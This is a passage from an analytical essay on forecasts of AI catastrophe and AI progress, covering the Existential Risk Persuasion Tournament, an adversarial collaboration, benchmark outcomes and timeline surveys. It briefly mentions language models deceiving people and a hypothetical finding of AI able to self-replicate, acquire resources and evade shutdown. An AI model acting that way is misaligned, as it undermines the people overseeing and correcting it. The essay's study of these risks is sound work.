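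Part of the reassurance has since weakened. In the podcast episode *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord described how reinforcement learning had made language models pursue goals and sometimes deceive people. A forecaster who lowered her estimate in 2024 because language models were not agents should now reverse that reduction. But Ord's original estimate of 1 in 10 already assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, so the fact that models now pursue goals again is not alone a reason to go above it.

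## Tournament forecasts of AI catastrophe that start from base rates

Ord and Carlsmith each published their own estimate of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in June 2022 and gave participants four months to try to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate (published accounts differ on which group was slightly larger).

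The tournament had four stages and 59 questions. Participants made their own forecasts and then revised them in teams. Their background material listed earlier estimates of the risks. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good rationales.

The tournament's organisers could not score forecasts for 2100 for decades, and could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each participant also predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters and experts, and earned a high score if those predictions were right.

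This method rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, which improves accuracy only if those opinions are sound. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of risk. This only weakly supports the low estimates. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts together.

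The table gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI by 2100.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% | 6.3 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% | 3% | 8.1 |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would kill nearly everyone, which is 18% for superforecasters and 25% for experts. The groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether that catastrophe would kill nearly everyone.

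### Base rates in the written rationales

Several teams argued from the history of AI forecasting. One cited Ray Kurzweil, whose bold predictions about AGI had not come true, and another warned that AI experts had usually been far too optimistic about progress. Others argued from the history of disasters. One team thought killing even a tenth of humanity would be so difficult that the base rate made it very unlikely.

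The most common argument against extinction was that some people would be very hard to reach. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in uncontacted tribes. The second figure alone is twice the maximum number of survivors under the question's definition of extinction. This argument is about logistics and does not depend on a count of past cases.

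Participants who gave higher forecasts cited the speed of recent progress. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it, and one participant thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered the leading systems of 2022 very unlikely. Others pointed to companies' desire for profit or to slow progress on safety. In a separate forecasting contest, participants had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one most closely related to safety.

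The published extracts from these rationales almost never include a probability for the base rate or show how much a piece of evidence changed it. Some participants did use explicit numbers. One recalled that about an eighth of the group had copied Carlsmith's chain of premises and filled in their own probabilities.

Without the superforecasters' starting figure, a reader cannot tell whether they adjusted up or down. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the superforecasters considered extinction roughly ten times as likely from AI as from nuclear weapons, and roughly ten times as likely from nuclear weapons as from natural causes. Someone who started from their rate for natural causes, about 0.004%, would have multiplied the odds by about 100 to reach their 0.38% for AI, while someone who started from the 1 in 22 that Laplace's rule gives for a list of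 twenty feared technologies would have divided the odds by about 12.

The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. They were clearly not extending a constant historical rate, because a constant yearly risk that reached 0.38% by 2100 would have reached about 0.04% by 2030, some 400 times their figure. Nearly all the risk they saw came from AI that did not yet exist, so their forecasts depended on when that AI would arrive and what it would do.

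Past hype about AI is evidence about how powerful it will become. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He guessed that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

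### Forecasts that assume AGI by 2070

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. The first row of the table gives the survey respondents' earlier tournament forecasts.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio of odds |
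|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9.0 |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.4 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 multiplies the superforecasters' odds by 4.5 and the experts' by 3.1. For a single coherent forecaster, these figures would also limit the chance of AGI. The total probability of extinction must be at least as large as the part that comes from worlds with AGI by 2070:

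> P(extinction) ≥ P(extinction | AGI) × P(AGI)
>
> 0.225% ≥ 1% × P(AGI), so P(AGI) ≤ 22.5%

She could put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 22.5% only if she saw no risk of extinction in worlds without it. If she gave extinction a 0.1% chance in those worlds, her probability of AGI by 2070 would have to be 14%.

The tournament's own AGI question was whether it would arrive by 2100, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alexander estimated by eye that participants split about 80–20 in favour. If the forecaster gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100 but at most 22.5% by 2070, she would have to put at least 57.5% on its arriving in the thirty years between. That is possible, but odd for someone who also thought AI had been progressing quickly.

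The superforecasters may not have held such a view, because a group's medians can imply a limit that most of its members exceed. The three hypothetical forecasters below, each with coherent forecasts, show how this can happen.

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| B | 15% | 0.2% | 1% |
| C | 90% | 5% | 5.5% |
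| Median | 90% | 0.2% | 1% |

Dividing the median forecasts for extinction gives at most a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, although two of the three people think AGI is 90% likely by then. To test whether the superforecasters were consistent, a reader would need each one's individual answers.

The superforecasters' medians also depended on who was included. Leaving out those who skipped the survey lowered their median forecast from 0.38% to 0.225%. Using the higher figure would raise the limit from 22.5% to 38%. The questions differed slightly too, because the tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction and the survey didn't define the term.

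In the last column of the survey table, assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap between the superforecasters and the experts only from a factor of 9 to a factor of 6, so the date of AGI explains little of it. Moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 then narrows the gap to a factor of 2.4. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about how soon disaster would follow AGI than about whether AGI would be dangerous.

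### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Some critics of the tournament thought the two sides had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a smaller project to test this. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks, with moderated video calls in which each person summarised the other's view (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

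Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers recruited safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI for the concerned group, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 1.2 and 0.75. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

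Outside news contributed a lot even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react. Only one of the six mentioned a base rate, after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

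The organisers also asked for forecasts that depended on events before 2030, to find out what would change people's minds. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. The table shows some of the most informative questions. The likelihood ratios use the groups' opening forecasts of 0.1% and 25% as their starting point.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: likelihood ratio | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: likelihood ratio |
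|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |
| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 13 | 5% | 0.6 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 10 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 1.0 | 20% | 0.19 |
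| Experts agree on a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 5% | 1.0 | 5% | 0.06 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 2.0 | 11.5% | 2.0 |

The sceptics would react strongly to a demonstration of dangerous AI. A theoretical solution would almost remove the concerned group's worry but would not affect the sceptics. Each group would also react far more if people like themselves changed their minds than if the other side's experts did.

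These ratios are rough because they come from medians. The concerned group's ten-minute forecast on a similar question about AI killing people implies a ratio of 1.8 instead of 0.6. The group's ratio for the METR finding was 1.0, but its members disagreed about what the finding would mean. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others thought it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time.

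Many often-discussed events, including faster economic growth in the United States by 2030, would barely change either group's forecast. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave it 10%. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, but the groups' conditional forecasts imply ratios of only 1.2 and 0.75 for such an event.

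### Why the best indicator would close so little of the gap

A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 208 to reach 20%, and the largest ratio in the table is 13. Evidence that both sides interpret in the same way leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged. For example, a war between major powers would double the odds in both groups.

The METR question did the most to reduce expected disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs. They illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. Blake's forecast would stay at about 0.2% whatever METR found, while Yael's would rise to 30.5% or fall to 19.4%.

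> METR finds the abilities: 30.5 − 0.2 = 30.3 points
>
> METR does not find them: 19.4 − 0.2 = 19.2 points

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then

> 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is about 5% smaller than the original gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

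The reduction is small because rational forecasters cannot expect their own forecasts to move in a particular direction. If the chance of the finding is Yael's 31.5%, her forecast stays at 22.9% on average and the expected gap does not shrink. If the chance is Blake's 15%, the expected gap shrinks by 8%. The question narrows the gap only because Yael thinks the finding is more likely than Blake does, and most of the narrowing comes from the likelier case, where METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

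The same effect can work in reverse. Another concerned participant, Riley, put the risk at 30% and said it would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates. Riley gave this a 20% chance, while the sceptic Claire gave it 1% and would have kept her near-zero forecast either way. A combined probability of about 5% makes the halving less likely than Riley expected, so the expected gap between their forecasts grows by about a tenth.

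Several indicators together might close more of the gap, but nobody can calculate how much from the published forecasts, because the organisers did not ask participants what they would believe if two or more of the events happened. Multiplying the ratios would count shared evidence twice, since an AI that could evade shutdown would also make superforecasters more likely to raise their estimates.

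### Explanations for the disagreement

Different priors could easily produce a gap this large. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff's figures for newly arrived species and for recognised threats to humanity differ by a factor of more than 1,000, while the two groups differ by a factor of 208.

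The groups' longer-range forecasts suggest that the sceptics' assumption was mainly about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being, so their odds differed by a factor of only 1.6. Some of this agreement comes from including milder outcomes, but the gap narrowed similarly in the tournament survey when only the deadline changed.

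The difficulty of killing everyone explains only part of the gap. When forecasters were asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%, so the odds still differed by a factor of 47.

The groups also differed in how much they trusted arguments with many steps. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, one reader asked whether the concerned group trusted such arguments in general or only about AI, where they might be defending a favourite idea. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it at length, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The first reader accepted this but thought long arguments about the future still usually turn out wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters was a bad sign.

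That seems a fair reason to give such arguments a small likelihood ratio, but it doesn't settle which side's argument needs more steps. The sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, while one concerned participant thought survival required many things to go right. Both groups could summarise most of the other's case, but a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the point about survival. This could matter a great deal, because a sceptic who overlooked that point would mark down only the other side's argument for its length.

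How the experts were selected explains part of the gap between them and the superforecasters in the tournament, and much more of the gap in the collaboration. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. McCluskey also did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he met. The collaboration's organisers deliberately chose people who disagreed, so its factor of 208 does not measure how far AI experts in general differ from superforecasters. The tournament's factor of 8 is a better but still imperfect estimate of that difference.

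Uneven effort is a less convincing explanation. Tournament participants complained that many people contributed little and that the discussion covered too many questions. But in the collaboration, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics also read material on AI risk, and most of them attended sessions with experts from organisations such as DeepMind. If a lack of effort had kept their forecasts low, this work should have raised them more than it did.

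Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament results, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong. They found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their near and distant forecasts is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from much more advanced AI would forecast the same way. Their overestimates of others' worry are stronger evidence, because the organisers could check what others thought.

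Accuracy so far gives little reason to prefer either group, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found nearly identical scores on short-run questions. Alexander is one of the few people to have published how much the tournament changed his estimate. He lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 0.5 to 0.7. He didn't lower it further mainly because the sceptical arguments McCluskey reported seemed weak to him. A larger update would require more confidence that the superforecasters' skill on short-run questions extends to events decades away, which nobody has yet been able to test.

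## Tournament forecasts of AI progress compared with outcomes

Participants in the 2022 tournament also answered shorter-run questions, some of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of these, out of a total of 172 that seems to count each deadline as a separate question.

AI progressed faster than either group expected on four measures. Three were tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

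| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

About a tenth of the outcomes that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, so one surprise of this size proves little, but four in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck.

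### No change, past trends and missed promises

As a base rate, a forecaster could assume that a figure would stay the same, extend its recent trend, or use how often similar promises had come true. For the three language tests, the trend was the natural choice because newer models had been scoring higher. For the Olympiad, there was no run of past results to extend. No AI had ever won a medal, so assuming no change put the chance of gold near zero.

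The teams that cited Ray Kurzweil's failed predictions were using the third kind of base rate. His predictions were about AGI, so they were a poor guide to a test on which scores were already rising. Forecasters' own mistakes would have been a better guide. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

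The probabilities alone don't show why the forecasts were wrong. A superforecaster might have given the MMLU result a 7.2% chance because she started by assuming no change and adjusted too little, or because she started from the trend and expected it to slow. The written reasoning on another question, about the cost of training, is more informative.

### The cost of the largest training run

Participants forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median was $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts, although only five or six AI specialists answered questions of this kind. A similar question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* had resolved at $178 million by December 2024. That is five times the superforecasters' median and well above their typical 95th-percentile forecast of $70 million.

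Hadshar summarizes the teams' reasoning in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. People with low forecasts applied a modest multiplier to current costs, which they described as stable at around $10 million. People with high forecasts assumed that spending would soon reach the scale of company budgets or past mega-projects.

Starting from $10 million, the superforecasters adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, multiplying by 3.5 when they needed to multiply by about 18. Hadshar mentions an analysis that put the doubling time of these costs at about six months. At that rate, $10 million in mid-2022 would grow to $320 million by the end of 2024, 1.8 times the actual figure. The superforecasters were right to forecast less than this trend implied, but a modest cut would have been enough, and their median was only about a ninth of $320 million.

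Some teams knew about the trend but argued that it could not last, because companies were cutting costs and a shortage of data would keep language models small. Still, starting from the wrong base rate seems to explain the error better than adjusting too little. Forecasters who started from no change needed reasons to predict an 18-fold rise, but simply extending the trend would have missed by less than a factor of two.

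Outdated data made some base rates worse. On a related question about the price of computing, a few participants used figures so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones. Debate did not reliably improve forecasts. The experts initially forecast a much higher cost for the largest run by 2030 than the superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after discussion.

The error grew with the length of the forecast. The superforecasters' medians imply that costs would double every 8.4 years after 2024 and reach about $300 million in 2050, which is less than Grok 4 cost in 2025. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, its median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, and the slow growth in spending was the largest reason. Cotra forecast a $1 billion run for 2025, about twice the cost of Grok 4.

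### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress.

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts' median forecast for carbon capture was 60 times the outcome, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. A record of missed promises would have been a useful starting point for that question. But a forecaster who had learned from such misses to distrust optimistic projections would have done badly on the AI questions.

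The superforecasters expected less change than the experts on all these questions, which made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

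Individual tournament participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

The algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The algorithms' success is a good reason to write down the trend before adjusting it, but it doesn't show that extending a trend works equally well when progress speeds up.

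### What the results imply about the two groups

Someone deciding whom to trust on AI could treat each group's forecasts as a hypothesis and compare the probabilities they gave to the four AI outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios in the first table would multiply:

> 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 = about 65

A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups would then give the experts over 98% of the weight.

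The four outcomes were not independent, though, because the same improvement in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and probably helped at the Olympiad too. A forecaster who underestimated that improvement would get all four questions wrong. If the four results are counted as one observation, the ratio is about 2.8 (their geometric mean), and the experts' share of the weight rises only from 50% to 74%. The right share is somewhere between 74% and the figure for four independent results, probably nearer 74%.

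A large shift in trust toward the AI experts would have a limited effect on a forecast of extinction. Weighting the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally gives 1.7%, and giving the experts 74% of the weight gives 2.3%. The increase from 1.7% to 2.3% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.4.

That calculation also assumes that people who forecast benchmarks well are better at judging the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on long-run risks and found only correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. But so few of the 38 questions were about AI that this test could easily miss a link between skill at forecasting AI and views about its dangers.

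More questions will resolve in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts by a ratio of 9 if he has, but the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.1, if he hasn't. When both groups consider an event unlikely, its not happening is usually only weak evidence for the group that gave it the lower probability.

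### Forecasts made since the tournament

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, industry specialists, economists and policy experts, along with 60 superforecasters. Its short-run forecasts have also tended to be too low.

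The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This was less dramatic than it looks, because 33% meant five problems out of fifteen, and a commenter noted that earlier models had together already solved three.

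The next spring, panellists forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model (the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

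In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematics problems has a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The 60% now looks reasonable, but most of that probability must have been for years after 2026. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for a result of this kind was about 2054.

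Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's review is less systematic than the tournament scoring, and many of the outcomes share a cause, so they are not independent tests. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on total output or employment by now.

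Todd's clearest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel forecast. AI scored about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He had also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

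In a survey of 421 people that opened around the end of 2024, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7% (Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*). Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far from a typical sample. Their accuracy on other questions was more mixed.

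| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On Cybench, some forecasters who explained their forecasts relied on a general sense that the tasks were hard instead of extending the trend. On revenue, many did extend a trend, but the median forecast was too low for two reasons, which contributed roughly equally. First, the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiplier applied to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Second, revenue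 grew about 4.8-fold in the year, more than the 3.4-fold growth the median forecast implied.

In a second test of whether short-run accuracy favours a particular long-run view, survey respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

Extending a trend still requires judgement about where to start. FrontierMath's best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. Measured from 2%, the odds of solving a problem rose 34-fold by the end of 2025, and another 34-fold rise would give a score of 96% a year later. If the trend starts at 24% instead, the odds slightly more than doubled, and repeating that rise would give 60%. Both projections are far above Todd's 32%, though he did not yet have the year-end score.

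Expecting acceleration can also lead to forecasts that are too fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% after getting more data. But the scenario underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

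## Timeline revisions after ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Several groups that had published timelines shortly before ChatGPT published new ones within a year. Corrected for elapsed time, the new timelines roughly doubled each group's odds that its milestone would arrive by a given date, although one median date moved by about 8 years and another by 48.

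### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. The 2022 survey ran from June to early August and the 2023 survey ran in October, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released between them. AI Impacts asked most respondents when machines could outdo people at every task. It told them to consider what would be feasible rather than what companies would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each respondent gave three pairs of year and probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. A smaller group answered the same kind of question about every occupation.

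Grace and colleagues published these dates for the three surveys.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance to the tasks milestone by 2047, so that is a convenient date for the calculation. For the 2022 survey, Epoch AI estimated a 12% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2050, and a straight line between those points gives 36% by 2047. The 2022 respondents also gave a 10% chance by 2029, seven years ahead, which amounts to about 1.7% for the fourteen months between the surveys. Then

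> 2022 forecast, given no arrival by October 2023: (36 − 1.7) / (100 − 1.7) = 35%
>
> odds before: 35/65 = 0.54
>
> odds after: 50/50 = 1
>
> implied likelihood ratio: 1 / 0.54 = 1.9

The same steps also give a ratio of 1.9 for 2027, and 2.0 for the occupations milestone by 2116. The 48-year change in the occupations forecast was therefore about as large an update as the 13-year change in the tasks forecast. The occupations curve rises so slowly that a modest change in probability moves its median by decades.

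Elapsed time also explains why the 10% date for tasks slipped from 2025 to 2029 between 2016 and 2022. Six years had passed without the milestone, and after correcting for them, researchers had raised their odds of an earlier arrival by a factor of about 1.2. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, made a similar point about the median, which was 45 years away in 2016 and 37 in 2022. Over the next fourteen months, researchers raised their odds by a further factor of 1.9.

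The 2022 and 2023 surveys drew different samples. In 2022 AI Impacts invited half of the recent authors from two conferences, and 738 people took part. In 2023 it invited authors from six venues, and 2,778 took part. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the old and new venues differed by only about three months on the tasks milestone, so the added venues hardly affected that forecast, but the gap for occupations was six years. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected the tasks milestone 11 years sooner than the others did, but even a rise of ten percentage points in their share would have moved the combined date by only about a year. Chance is also unlikely to explain the change between surveys, because a test on half of the sample gave a p-value of 0.0001.

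These checks show that opinion in the field changed, but showing that individual researchers changed their minds requires surveying the same people twice. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did this in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents they recontacted from the 2016 survey had moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) adds that Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of the milestone.

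### The Metaculus question

The median forecast on Barnett's Metaculus question about general AI had been moving for years before ChatGPT. According to a commenter on *6 year decrease of Metaculus AGI prediction*, it rose from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039 on 11 October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2040 at the end of that month, and the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) gives the same year for the November median. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported a median of October 2031 soon after GPT-4 came out.

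The median therefore fell by seven or eight years in the year before ChatGPT's release and by another eight or nine in the months after it. The Decoder reports a steeper fall, from mid-2057 to 2031 in a single year, but 2057 is hard to reconcile with the other readings.

In October 2022 the Metaculus forecast gave a 29% chance by 2030, which implies about 33% by October 2031. Correcting for the months that passed lowers this to 32%, so the later forecast of 50% implies an odds ratio of 2.1.

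The correction matters more over a longer period. By early 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2030. The October 2022 forecast had given about a 29% chance of arrival by that date, including a 10% chance of arrival by 2025. Ruling out that 10% lowers the 29% to 21% and raises the implied ratio from 2.4 to 3.7.

Two things besides evidence could have moved the median. The number of forecasters grew from 314 in October 2022 to about 1,500 in early 2025, and newcomers may have expected AGI sooner. The question's criteria may also be easier to meet than its title suggests. Another commenter on the 2022 thread warned that AI had almost solved the four tasks the criteria require, and that a system could pass all four without being able to automate all human work.

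The median AGI forecast moved from 2032 to 2047 and back to 2031, but these readings give no reason to call the forecasters irrational. Augenblick and Rabin's test measures movement by summing the squared changes in a probability. Most of the readings don't include a probability for a fixed date, so the test can only give a rough limit. The six well-separated readings between August 2020 and October 2025 give five changes. Even if the probability of AGI by 2040 had jumped by 20 points each time, total movement would be 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, far below the cutoff of about 1.3 for a forecaster who starts at 50%. Daily figures would show more movement than six readings do.

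### Samotsvety and Cotra

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. In September 2022 the team put the chance of AGI at 32% within twenty years and 73% by 2100. Eight members met on 21 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the team published their new forecasts (Samotsvety, 2023). They defined AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed person with access to experts, even when the judges tried hard to expose it. On average they gave it a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, which implies about 50% by late 2042. Compared with the September forecast, the odds of AGI were 2.1 times as high for 2042 and 1.6 times as high for 2100.

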